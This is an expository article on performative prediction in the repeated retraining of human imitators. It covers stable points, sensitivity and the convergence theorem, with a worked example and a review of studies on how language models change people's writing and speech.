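# Performative Prediction and the Repeated Retraining of Human Imitators

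## What does it mean for an imitator to change the people it imitates?

Performative prediction is the part of machine learning theory about models whose use changes the data they predict. A navigation service that forecasts light traffic on a road sends drivers there, which increases the traffic. A bank that predicts a default and therefore charges the applicant a higher interest rate makes the default more likely. In imitation learning, engineers record what a person or a group does and fit a model that acts the same way. Both subjects apply when people keep working alongside a model that copies them. For example, a program may learn to propose email replies from replies people wrote. Once the program is in use, people accept some proposals, edit others and perhaps drift towards its phrasing, and their replies become the training data for its next version.

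The model in such a loop is the *imitator*, and the person or population whose actions it learns from is the *demonstrator*. The demonstrator's behaviour may depend on the imitator. The *unassisted demonstrator* is the demonstrator as they behave when no imitator is in use, and the *influenced demonstrator* is the same person or population as they behave while a particular imitator is in use. Ordinary imitation learning assumes the two are identical.

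### Imitation learning and log loss

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe imitation learning using *policies*. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to every possible action in every situation. Nobody can observe the demonstrator's policy directly. The learner gets a set of records, each a sequence of situations and the actions the demonstrator took in them, with no score for how well those actions worked out. The literature usually calls the demonstrator an "expert", but Foster and colleagues stress that the expert's policy is arbitrary and need not be good. A learner trained to imitate poor drivers therefore succeeds if it drives poorly in the same way.

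The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats imitation as ordinary prediction of the action from the situation. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard way of training language models on text is a special case of this, in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of a word).

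The loss function, the penalty that training tries to minimize, determines what counts as a good prediction. A common choice is *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action that occurred. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1 and 0.693 (with natural logarithms) if it was 0.5, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Suppose the demonstrator picks action A 60% of the time and action B otherwise. A model that gives A a probability q has an expected loss of −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q). This comes to 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.696 at q = 0.7, and it reaches its lowest value, 0.673, at q = 0.6. One might have expected the model to do best by always backing the more common action, and under a loss that only counts mistakes it would. Log loss rules that out, because a model certain of A would pay an infinite penalty the first time B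 occurred. The same holds for any number of actions. If the demonstrator's probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the model's are q₁, q₂ and so on, then the model's expected log loss exceeds the loss of the demonstrator's own distribution by

Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best fit under log loss is the demonstrator's own action distribution.

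Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by announcing F when the outcome follows a distribution F. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that the loss that developers use to train large language models is the logarithmic score with the sign reversed.

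To recover the demonstrator's policy in practice, the imitator needs enough data and a model class that contains the demonstrator's true policy, a condition called *realizability*. Without realizability, log loss favours the model with the smallest divergence from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations that occur in the data.

Another assumption, often unstated, is that the demonstrator stays the same whatever the learner does. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes a forecast has no effect on the outcome, and cites McCarthy (1956) as making this assumption explicit. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) raises a related worry about systems that infer what people want from what they do. A person who shows a robot how to do a task gets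 quicker with practice, and a person who uses a recommender system may still be finding out which music they like. The study found evidence that treating such people as unchanging is harmful. These people change because they are learning about the task or about themselves. An imitator's own output is an additional cause of change, and each new version of the imitator can change that output again.

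### Distribution maps, stable points and optima

Economists studied this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with authority would change the economy and so make itself wrong. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the reply that Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave in 1954. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when the public forecast is ŷ, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecast comes true after publication if R(ŷ) = ŷ. If R is continuous, its graph runs unbroken from the left edge of the unit square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal at some point, where the forecast equals the outcome it causes. The argument proves that such a forecast exists but doesn't give a method for finding one.

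Machine learning researchers took up the subject in 2020, when Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues released the first version of *Performative Prediction* (2021). The paper's central device is the *distribution map* D, which takes the parameters θ of a deployed model and returns D(θ), the distribution of data that arises while that model is in use. Each data point z is a pair (x, y), where x is the features the model uses to make its prediction and y is the outcome. For an imitator, x is the situation and y is the action.

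The map depends only on the model currently deployed, so a model deployed in January and again in June produces the same data both times, whatever models were deployed in between. The map also describes people after they have finished adjusting to the model, which can take hours for drivers and years for loan applicants, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026).

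Once the data depend on the model, it is no longer enough to speak of a model's loss. One has to say which model was in use when the data arose. The *decoupled performative risk* does this by keeping the two roles apart:

DPR(θ, θ′) = the expected loss of model θ′ on data drawn from D(θ).

The *performative risk*, PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ), is a model's loss on the data distribution that results from its own use. Retraining holds the data distribution fixed at D(θₜ), the one under the current model, and picks the next model θₜ₊₁ to minimise DPR(θₜ, ·). Repeating this step is *repeated retraining*, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimization.

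A model can now be the best one in two senses. A *performatively stable point* is a model with the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment induces. If its developers retrain on data collected while it is in use, they get the same model back. A *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest performative risk, where each candidate is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would induce. The two coincide when the distribution map is constant, but in general they differ.

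Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX, where θ is its only parameter. The coin's natural bias is μ, and ε is how strongly the forecast influences the coin. Under squared loss, the stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With illustrative values of μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, and with X = +1, the coin would land heads 60% of the time if the forecast had no influence. The stable model forecasts 62.5%, which matches how often heads then comes up. The optimal model forecasts 66.7%, but heads comes up only 63.3% of the time. Its loss is still slightly lower, because its forecast moves the coin further from even odds, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

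Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. The model's predictions improve because it moves the data to where prediction is easier. They also observe that stability is much easier to check than optimality. To check stability, developers need only collect data under current conditions and see whether any other model fits them better. To check optimality, they would have to know what data every other model would have produced. The drawback of the stability check is that it uses only data collected under current conditions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that contradicts what they already believe.

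An imitator's purpose is to match people, not to make them predictable, so the stable point seems the more natural target. The *response map* r is the part of the distribution map that takes a deployed imitator to the influenced demonstrator's action probabilities. With log loss, unlimited data and realizability, the best fit to the data is the policy that generated them, so retraining an imitator π returns r(π). An imitator is therefore stable exactly when r(π) = π, that is, when people who live with it behave as it does. Similarly, Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under any strictly proper score, a forecast is performatively stable if and only if it equals the distribution of outcomes it brings about.

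How strongly the data respond to the model is the *sensitivity* of the distribution map. Perdomo and colleagues call D ε-sensitive if every pair of models θ and θ′ satisfies

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖₂.

The distance on the right is the ordinary straight-line distance between two sets of parameters. The distance on the left is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this is the least work, in mass times distance, needed to reshape one pile into the other. The inequality is a Lipschitz condition, and the sensitivity, the smallest ε that satisfies it, is a Lipschitz constant. A sensitivity of zero means that the data never change, as in ordinary supervised learning. Under some further conditions on the loss, a small enough sensitivity guarantees that repeated retraining converges.

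The number depends on how we measure the difference between two models. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that people in most real settings see a model's outputs and not its parameters, so two models with different parameters but the same outputs should have the same effect. For an imitator, the natural measure is the difference in action probabilities, because those determine what people see.

### Influence on situations and influence on responses

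An imitator can change the situations people face, which shifts the distribution of x, or it can change what people do in a given situation, which shifts the probability of y given x. Many real systems will do both, but the two kinds of change have quite different consequences for retraining.

In the credit simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, only x changes. Loan applicants adjust features such as their number of open credit lines to lower their predicted risk, but this doesn't change whether they default. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) studies a change in y alone. Its example is an early warning system in schools, where the prediction a student receives affects whether the student later graduates but not the student's background or past test scores.

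An imitator can change the situations that arise or the way people respond to them. A driving model that drifts towards the edge of the road meets views that its demonstrator, who stayed in lane, never produced. Foster and colleagues describe the general problem, in which small early deviations lead the imitator into situations where it imitates less accurately. A person who took the wheel at that point would still steer as they always would have in that situation. An email program that suggests replies changes the person's response when someone who used to answer a certain question with a paragraph now answers the same question with the suggested two-line reply.

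If the imitator changes only which situations come up, the demonstrator's policy remains the best fit, because it has the lowest expected log loss in every situation, however often each one occurs. Retraining on the new data then helps the imitator learn situations that the old data did not cover. This argument assumes realizability, meaning that the model can represent the demonstrator's policy. A model too simple to fit every situation has to trade some off against others, and the best compromise depends on which situations are common.

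If the imitator changes how people respond, however, the new data come from a different policy. More data and a better learner do not help, because they make the imitator reproduce the new policy more faithfully.

Which of these descriptions applies depends partly on what the records contain. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that in lending, a high predicted risk leads to a high interest rate, which raises the risk, but a model that took the interest rate as an input could avoid the resulting error. An email program could do something similar if its training data included the proposal each person saw. The proposal would then be part of the situation, and the person's policy for responding to situations might not have changed. If the records contain only the email and the reply, nobody can tell which replies the program prompted.

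### A running example

An invented example shows influence on responses in its simplest form. People repeatedly face the same situation and choose between A and B. Without help, they choose A half the time. An imitator then starts showing each person a suggestion before they choose. When it suggests A, people choose A 90% of the time, and when it suggests B, they choose A 30% of the time. The records contain the choices but not the suggestions.

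The imitator draws each suggestion from its own learned distribution, so it suggests A with probability q, where q is the share of A in its training data. The people who use it then choose A with probability

r(q) = 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q.

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe two-outcome problems with such a pair of probabilities, one for each possible prediction. Oesterheld and colleagues use a straight-line response of this kind in their simulations of forecasts.

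The first imitator learns from unassisted people and matches them exactly, with q = 0.5. Once it is deployed, half its users see A suggested and half see B, and the share who choose A rises to 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 60%. The share rises because seeing A raises the rate of choosing A by 40 percentage points, while seeing B lowers it by only 20. The imitator is now ten points off for the people who use it. Its developers retrain it on the new choices and get q = 0.6, and when they deploy that version, the share rises again.

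| Times retrained | Imitator suggests A | People then choose A | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 10 |
| 1 | 60% | 66% | 6 |
| 2 | 66% | 69.6% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 69.6% | 71.8% | 2.2 |
| Stable point | 75% | 75% | 0 |

Solving q = 0.3 + 0.6q gives the stable point, q = 0.75. At this point, 75 out of 100 people see the suggestion A and on average 67.5 of them follow it, while the other 25 see the suggestion B and on average 7.5 of them choose A anyway, so 75 choose A in total. Each round of retraining multiplies the imitator's distance from the stable point by 0.6, so the distance falls from 0.25 to 0.15, 0.09 and then 0.054. After t rounds, q is 0.75 − 0.25 × 0.6ᵗ, which is 74.8% after ten rounds.

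That factor of 0.6 is the sensitivity. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the Wasserstein distance between two populations is the difference between their shares of A, and a change in q changes the share of A by 0.6 times as much.

The example's assumptions favor retraining. It has only one situation, the developers have unlimited data, and people adjust fully before the next version arrives. Their reaction is also fairly mild and linear. With a stronger or more abrupt reaction, repeated retraining might not settle. Even if it does, the imitator may not match how people would choose without its suggestions. At 75%, it reproduces the influenced demonstrator without error, but the same people would choose A half the time with the suggestions switched off.

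## How much do people change when an imitator is deployed?

The sensitivity of 0.6 in the running example was invented. Plenty of evidence shows that people change when they work alongside language models and other learning machines. Much less of it shows how the change varies from one model to another, which we need to know to estimate sensitivity.

Comparing people with and without a model is not enough to show how people respond to it. Suppose a researcher deploys the first imitator from the running example, which suggests A half the time, and sees the share of people who choose A rise from 50% to 60%. At least three quite different populations would produce this result.

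| Choose A after seeing A | Choose A after seeing B | Sensitivity | Share choosing A after many retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 60% |
| 90% | 30% | 0.6 | 75% |
| 100% | 20% | 0.8 | 100% |

In the top row, the presence of an assistant nudges people towards A, whatever it suggests. In the bottom row, people follow the suggestions so closely that retraining eventually eliminates B. The researcher can tell these populations apart only by deploying a second model that suggests A at a different rate, or by recording which suggestion each person saw.

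Most of the evidence concerns chatbots and writing assistants, which are not pure imitators because their developers train them to predict human text and then train them further in other ways. The resulting models use some words far more often than people do. This makes their influence easier to detect, because researchers can look for those words in what people write and say.

### Published writing and recorded speech

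*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) listed 379 general-purpose words, such as "delves" and "potential", that became much more common in biomedical abstracts in 2024. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, applied the list to about 1.2 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025. For each word, they fitted a straight line to its frequency in 2018–2022 and extended the line to 2025 to estimate how often authors would have used the word if language models had never arrived.

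By this estimate, "these" should have appeared in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. Even if every abstract that models helped write contained "these", they must have helped write at least a quarter of all abstracts (0.17/0.67) to produce this excess. Combining many words gives tighter estimates. By the end of 2025, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of a model's help. For all of 2025, the estimate for full papers is 37% in countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% elsewhere. Papers from elsewhere used to contain far fewer of the listed words than papers from the mostly native-speaking countries, but by 2025 they contained nearly as many.

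These percentages count papers that carry traces of a model, but do not measure how far the authors themselves have changed. An author may have pasted in a chatbot's sentence or may have picked up its vocabulary from reading. Chatbots may also have changed who publishes and how much, which would affect situations as well as responses. Holzwarth and colleagues believe that direct editing outweighs any change in people's own vocabulary, and point out that some authors now avoid the telltale words. All of these effects end up in the text, so distinguishing them makes no difference to a future model trained on these papers, but it matters a great deal for predicting how the same authors would write without a chatbot.

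A trend line also cannot fully separate the effect of language models from ordinary changes in the language. The researchers acknowledge that it becomes less reliable the further it extends past 2022.

Peer reviews allow a somewhat better comparison. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. A detection program had classified about 21% of the reviews as written by a language model. They selected papers that had one such review and one by a human, which gave them about 18,000 reviews. The model-written reviews gave scores a point higher on average and put less weight on the clarity and significance of the research. Differences between papers cannot explain the gap, since both reviews concern the same paper. But the reviewers who had a model write their reviews may have been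 more lenient, or less interested, to begin with.

It is harder to pass off a chatbot's words as one's own in speech than in writing. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, compared more than 30,000 papers with 1,000 talks from machine learning conferences and found that words typical of language models, such as "significant", had become more frequent in both. But many speakers prepare their talks in writing, possibly with a chatbot's help.

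Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, which now covers recordings up to April 2026. They trained a classifier to recognise spontaneous speech and kept 824,634 episodes that it identified as spontaneous. They then used synthetic control. For each word that ChatGPT overuses, they looked for words that it neither overuses nor avoids and whose frequency had followed a similar path before its release in November 2022. They used a weighted average of these words' frequencies to estimate how often people would have said the overused word without ChatGPT.

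In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a general sample, while sports podcasts had a slight fall. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT overused most, 28 became more common. The researchers also repeated the analysis with 28 false release dates, all early enough for the follow-up period to end before ChatGPT existed. On average, use of the overused words did not accelerate after these dates, which makes general drift an unlikely explanation. But because ChatGPT reached everyone at once, the analysis compares words rather than people with and without access.

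The trend then reversed, and by early 2026 "delve" had fallen to 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. The models had changed in the meantime. Editing scientific abstracts with GPT-3.5 multiplied the odds of "delve" appearing by about 380, compared with about 40 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 used the word less than human authors did.

The deployed model changed and people's speech later changed in the same direction, which is roughly the comparison needed to estimate sensitivity. But the public was also learning to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI writing, and Yakura and colleagues suggest that some speakers began to avoid it for that reason. The podcast data are not enough to separate the two causes. If avoidance was part of it, the distribution map is also too simple, because it assumes that the same model always has the same effect. People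 who have learned to find "delve" embarrassing would not respond to GPT-3.5 today as they did in 2023.

### Experiments that compare a model with no model

Random assignment controls for drift, because both groups live through the same period. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) studied 60 people who had always lived in India and 58 who had always lived in the United States. Each participant wrote about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and then wrote an email asking for leave. 65 of them were randomly assigned to see short completions from GPT-4o as they typed, and the other 53 wrote without suggestions.

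The writers accepted only about one suggestion in eight, but accepted text made up 53% of the average Indian essay and 42% of the average American one. Between Indian and American essays on the same topic, the average score for similarity in meaning was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, a rise of 0.44 standard deviations. Suggestions brought Indian writers 0.22 standard deviations closer to unassisted Americans, but brought Americans only 0.12 closer to unassisted Indians. A simple classifier could identify a writer's nationality from the leave requests 83% of the time when people wrote alone, but only 60% of the time when they had suggestions.

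Random assignment makes a convincing case that the suggestions caused the effect. But the tests overstate the significance of the results because they treat nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as independent when they come from only 118 writers. Since everyone faced the same four tasks, the experiment shows an influence on how people responded. It used only one model, so it cannot show how a different model would have changed those responses. Half of a typical assisted essay came from GPT-4o, so it is unclear how the same people would have written without it the next day.

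Abdulhai and colleagues ran a similar trial with 100 Americans, who wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They assigned 45 people to write alone and gave the other 55 access to the model gpt-4o-mini, to use however they liked. About half of those with access mostly kept to their own text, and 12 refused to let the model write any of the essay. The others let it write much of the essay, and the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than in the group that wrote alone. The heavy users also described their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but were no less satisfied with them.

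The result for neutral essays is weaker than it looks, because the researchers assigned access to the chatbot at random but participants chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no strong view on money and happiness might write a neutral essay anyway and also be glad to let a chatbot do the work. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem, though the average effect would be smaller. Here too, everyone with access had the same model.

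### Experiments that compare different models

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring sensitivity in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned 507 to write alone, 508 to write with an assistant that argued social media was good, and 491 to write with one that argued it was bad. Both assistants ran on GPT-3 with hidden instructions.

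Separate judges then rated each sentence on a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good). Each assistant moved the average opinion in the posts by about 0.29 in its own direction, or half a standard deviation. Convenience explained part of this shift, because people who finished quickly moved further, but those who spent four to six minutes on a five-sentence post still moved by 0.20. In a survey taken afterwards without an assistant, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effects in the survey were 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations for the two assistants, less than half of those in the posts. An imitator trained on the posts would therefore learn from a larger shift than occurred in people's own opinions.

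The judges also rated a sample of the assistants' suggestions, so the difference between the users can be compared with the difference between the models. Of the complete sentences the assistants suggested, 86% supported the intended view and 8% were balanced. Of the sentences that users began and the assistants finished, only 62% supported the intended view.

Yakura and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment that allows this calculation. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one word from each of several pairs, such as "mug" and "cup". The researchers randomly chose which set of words each person's chatbot used. When players described the pictures aloud, they used a given word 61% of the time if their chatbot had used it and 17% of the time if it had used the alternative. After three minutes of puzzles, they described new pictures with no chatbot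 present, and the figures were 58% and 23%. When they then had to choose one word from each pair, they chose the chatbot's word 63% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

Neither team reports a sensitivity, but their figures allow some rough arithmetic.

| What people did | Difference between the two models | Difference between their users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
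| Described pictures during the game | 100 points | 44 points | 0.44 |
| Described new pictures afterwards | 100 points | 36 points | 0.36 |
| Chose between two words afterwards | 100 points | 26 points | 0.26 |
| Wrote posts (models compared on complete sentences) | 1.60 to 1.72 | 0.58 | about 0.35 |
| Wrote posts (models compared on finished sentences) | 0.86 to 1.24 | 0.58 | 0.47 to 0.67 |

If 63% of people choose a word when their chatbot has used it, then 37% choose it when the chatbot has used the other word, a difference of 26 points. The differences for the posts are on the scale from −1 to 1, and their ranges allow for suggestions that were neither balanced nor clearly on the intended side. The calculation assumes that the two assistants were equally one-sided.

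All of these ratios are below one, as in the running example, where each round of retraining brought the imitator closer to the stable point. But it would be rash to rely on them for a real system, because they come from single sessions with GPT-3 and GPT-4o and cover only one opinion and a few pairs of synonyms. People who use an assistant every day for a year may adapt more, or learn to resist its influence. Sensitivity is also the largest ratio over all pairs of models, so the ratio for any one pair is only a lower bound on it.

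Studies of people who teach or work with learning machines have also varied the machine. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) studies people who train a program by approving or disapproving of its decisions. Much earlier work had assumed that this feedback depended only on the behaviour the person wanted to teach. According to the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), the researchers tested this assumption by having people watch behaviour that was good, average or bad by design. The feedback depended on the learner's current policy. A trainer may praise a mediocre action while it is still an improvement and criticise the same action once the learner can do better. Different models can therefore lead people to respond differently, but these responses are ratings rather than demonstrations, so we can learn little from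 them about how much people's own actions would change.

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, measured people's actions. Players moved a mouse or a finger to make a bar on a screen as small as possible. The bar's height depended on the player's position and on a hidden number that a machine chose. The machine's objective partly conflicted with the player's. By changing the number, the machine changed how each move affected the bar, which influenced how people responded.

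In one experiment, 20 people each played against seven versions of the machine, which adapted at different speeds. With the slowest version, players ended up near a Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its action alone. With the fastest, they reached an outcome that was better for them, since a machine that adjusts almost at once in effect lets the person lead. Because each person faced every version in random order, the change in their play must come from the machine.

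In a further experiment with 20 other people, the machine played pairs of trials using policies that differed slightly in one number. After each pair, it compared its own costs in the two trials and adjusted the number. Over ten rounds, this steered people towards the outcome that was best for the machine, to their detriment. The machine was not an imitator, and the players had been told what to minimise. But estimating sensitivity requires the same technique of changing a policy slightly and watching how people react.

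### How to measure sensitivity

A suitable experiment would begin with several versions of an imitator that differ by known amounts. Researchers would assign people at random to one version or to none and give them time to get used to it. They would then put everyone in the same situations and estimate how often each group takes each action. For versions i and j, the result of interest is the ratio

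d(rᵢ, rⱼ) / d(πᵢ, πⱼ),

where πᵢ stands for the action probabilities of version i, rᵢ for those of the people who use it, and d for a distance between distributions. In the running example, versions that suggest A 40% and 60% of the time would lead 54% and 66% of people to choose A, and the ratio would be 12/20, or 0.6.

Such an experiment needs many people. With 500 in each group, the margin of error on that 12-point difference is about 6 points, so the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. If one version always suggested A and the other always suggested B, their users would differ by 60 points, and the same number of people would be enough to estimate the ratio to within about 0.05. Jakesch and colleagues chose strongly one-sided assistants to find out how large the influence could be. But comparing extremes gives only the average slope between them. If people barely react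 until an imitator suggests A more than half the time and then react strongly, the average understates how much they react above that point. Successive versions in retraining often differ only a little, and they could all fall in that range. Researchers therefore need some versions that are close together, and enough people to tell their effects apart. They also have to allow for chance when they pick the largest ratio, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

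The denominator needs as much care as the numerator, and researchers should measure it by comparing what the versions do in identical situations. Abdulhai and colleagues did this for editing. They gave three language models 86 student essays from 2021, with an expert's comments on each, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. On a measure of how much the distribution of words changed, the students mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. The least intrusive model averaged 0.476, and the most intrusive scored nearly three times as high as the students. The comparison doesn't measure how people respond to the models, since nobody in it had used them, but it shows that assistants given the same job can differ a good deal.

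The ratio leaves out the people who get no imitator, but they show what the unassisted demonstrator does. If researchers keep withholding access from them at random, they also show how much behaviour would have drifted anyway. Yakura and colleagues' laboratory experiment had no such group, so it cannot show how often the players would have said "mug" without any chatbot.

People without access to an imitator can still pick up its habits from people who have access. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* reports on chains of players who learned a task from earlier players, where some chains began with machines. People who learned directly from the machines had about three times the odds of making a machine-like move as people in all-human chains. Three generations later, the odds were still nearly twice as high. If an experiment compared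 people with and without access, this spillover would make the imitator's effect look smaller than it is. Assigning whole workplaces or schools to a version, instead of individuals, would reduce the problem but require a larger experiment.

If an imitator samples its suggestions at random, developers may be able to measure how much it changes people's behavior without deploying a second version. They can record every suggestion and compare what people do after seeing A with what they do after seeing B. In the running example, the difference is 90% minus 30%, or 0.6. This works only if people react to the suggestion in front of them and not to the imitator's overall pattern of suggestions. The method would fail if a user came to trust an assistant because it usually suggests A, and developers could detect this only by comparing versions.

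No published study appears to have run the full experiment with an imitator trained on the people who then use it. Jakesch and colleagues come closest. They randomly assigned people to one of two versions of a model or to no model, and they measured the models' own output. But they compared only one pair of models in one sitting, and the models' opinions came from instructions, not from retraining on users' posts.

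Theorists have to assume how much people change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users whose preferences move a fraction β of the way towards the newest model's average output each round. The paper cites experiments with writing assistants as evidence that preferences do move, but β is a free parameter that can take any value above 0 and up to 1.

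## When does repeated retraining converge?

Repeated retraining converges if each change in the model causes a small enough change in the data, as in the running example, where the sensitivity is 0.6. But when a model has many parameters, even a small change in the data can sometimes lead to a very different best fit. Perdomo and colleagues proved a theorem in 2020 that accounts for both effects.

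### The convergence theorem

The theorem requires an ε-sensitive distribution map, so that changing the parameters by a distance d moves the data by at most εd.

The loss must also be γ-strongly convex. This means that for every data point z and all parameters θ and θ′,

ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)ᵀ(θ − θ′) + (γ/2) ‖θ − θ′‖₂².

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss in each parameter. Without its last term, the right-hand side describes a flat surface that touches the loss at θ′. The last term means that the loss curves upwards from that surface like a bowl, so moving a distance d from the bottom raises the loss by at least γd²/2. New data tilt the bowl, and the shallower it is, the further its bottom can move.

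The remaining condition is that the loss is β-jointly smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most β times the change in θ when z is fixed, and by at most β times the change in z when θ is fixed.

Let G(θ) be the model that developers get when they retrain on data from D(θ). Under these conditions, any two models θ and φ satisfy

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖₂ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖₂.

If ε is below γ/β, retraining is a contraction and converges to a unique stable point from any starting model. Convergence is linear, meaning each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than one.

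As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, the theorem does not assume realizability, so it also covers models too simple to reproduce what people do. Such a model can still reach a stable point, where it fits the data it induces as well as any model in its class can.

### Why it holds

The proof compares what happens after deploying θ and after deploying φ. To keep the proof short, we assume that the best-fitting models do not lie at the edge of the allowed parameter range, so the average gradient is zero at each of them. Let g_θ(u) be the average gradient at parameters u on data from D(θ).

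On these data, the bottom of the bowl is at G(θ). Since the bowl curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, the gradient at any other point u is at least γ times the distance from u to the bottom. Taking u = G(φ) gives

γ ‖G(φ) − G(θ)‖₂ ≤ ‖g_θ(G(φ))‖₂.

On data from D(φ), the gradient at G(φ) would be zero. The gradient on the right is therefore due entirely to the difference between the two sets of data. By sensitivity, we can reshape one distribution into the other by moving data points an average distance of at most ε‖θ − φ‖₂. By smoothness, moving a point changes its gradient by at most β times the distance. So

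‖g_θ(G(φ))‖₂ ≤ εβ ‖θ − φ‖₂.

Combining the two inequalities and dividing by γ gives the bound.

The rest follows from Banach's fixed point theorem. Each round changes the model by at most ρ = εβ/γ times as much as the round before, so the changes remaining after t rounds add up to at most ρᵗ/(1 − ρ) times the first change. This bound shrinks to zero as t grows, so the models converge to a limit, which retraining leaves unchanged. Retraining cannot leave two different models unchanged, because it brings any two models closer together.

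Developers can use the same sum to bound how far the current model is from the stable point. The distance is at most ρ/(1 − ρ) times the latest change. In the running example, ρ is 0.6, so the multiplier is 1.5. The third retraining moved the imitator from 66% to 69.6%, a change of 3.6 points, so the stable point can be at most 5.4 points away. It is exactly that far away, at 75%.

To get within a distance δ of the stable point θ_PS, it is enough to retrain

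t ≥ (1 − εβ/γ)⁻¹ log(‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖₂ / δ)

times. The first imitator in the running example starts 25 points away. For an accuracy of one point, the formula gives log(25)/0.4, or nine rounds after rounding up, though seven are enough in practice. With a factor of 0.9 it would take 31 rounds, and with 0.99 it would take 321. A company that released four versions a year would need almost eight years for 31 rounds.

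### Do imitators meet the conditions?

Most imitators do not meet these conditions as stated. A typical model gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If a person chose A, raising A's score always lowers the log loss on that record, but by less and less. The loss flattens out without reaching a minimum, so no positive γ satisfies the strong convexity condition.

Developers can add a regularizer, a penalty such as (γ/2)‖θ‖² that keeps the parameters small. Perdomo and colleagues did this in their credit simulation, with γ of about 0.054. Since β was at least 2, the theorem covered only sensitivities below about 0.027. The regularizer also makes imitation less accurate, because it pulls the imitator's probabilities away from those of the people it copies.

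*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) obtains the same kind of contraction factor from a weaker condition, which requires curvature only in the average loss, not in the loss on each record. This condition suits log loss better. If every action has some minimum probability, the curvature of the average log loss in the predicted probabilities is at least that minimum. But smoothness remains a problem, because the gradient grows without limit as a predicted probability approaches zero.

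Even when a loss is smooth and strongly convex, the theorem's condition for convergence can be far too strict. In the running example, the imitator's probability of suggesting A stays between 0.3 and 0.9. With this probability as the parameter, log loss has a γ of about 1.2 over that range, and its gradient changes by up to 11.1 when a choice switches from A to B. The theorem's factor is then 0.6 × 11.1/1.2, or roughly 5.4, which is above 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. With squared loss, β and γ are both 2 and the factor is 0.6, so it does. But both losses are lowest at people's true share of A, so developers would get the same imitator in every round with either loss, and retraining converges with log loss too.

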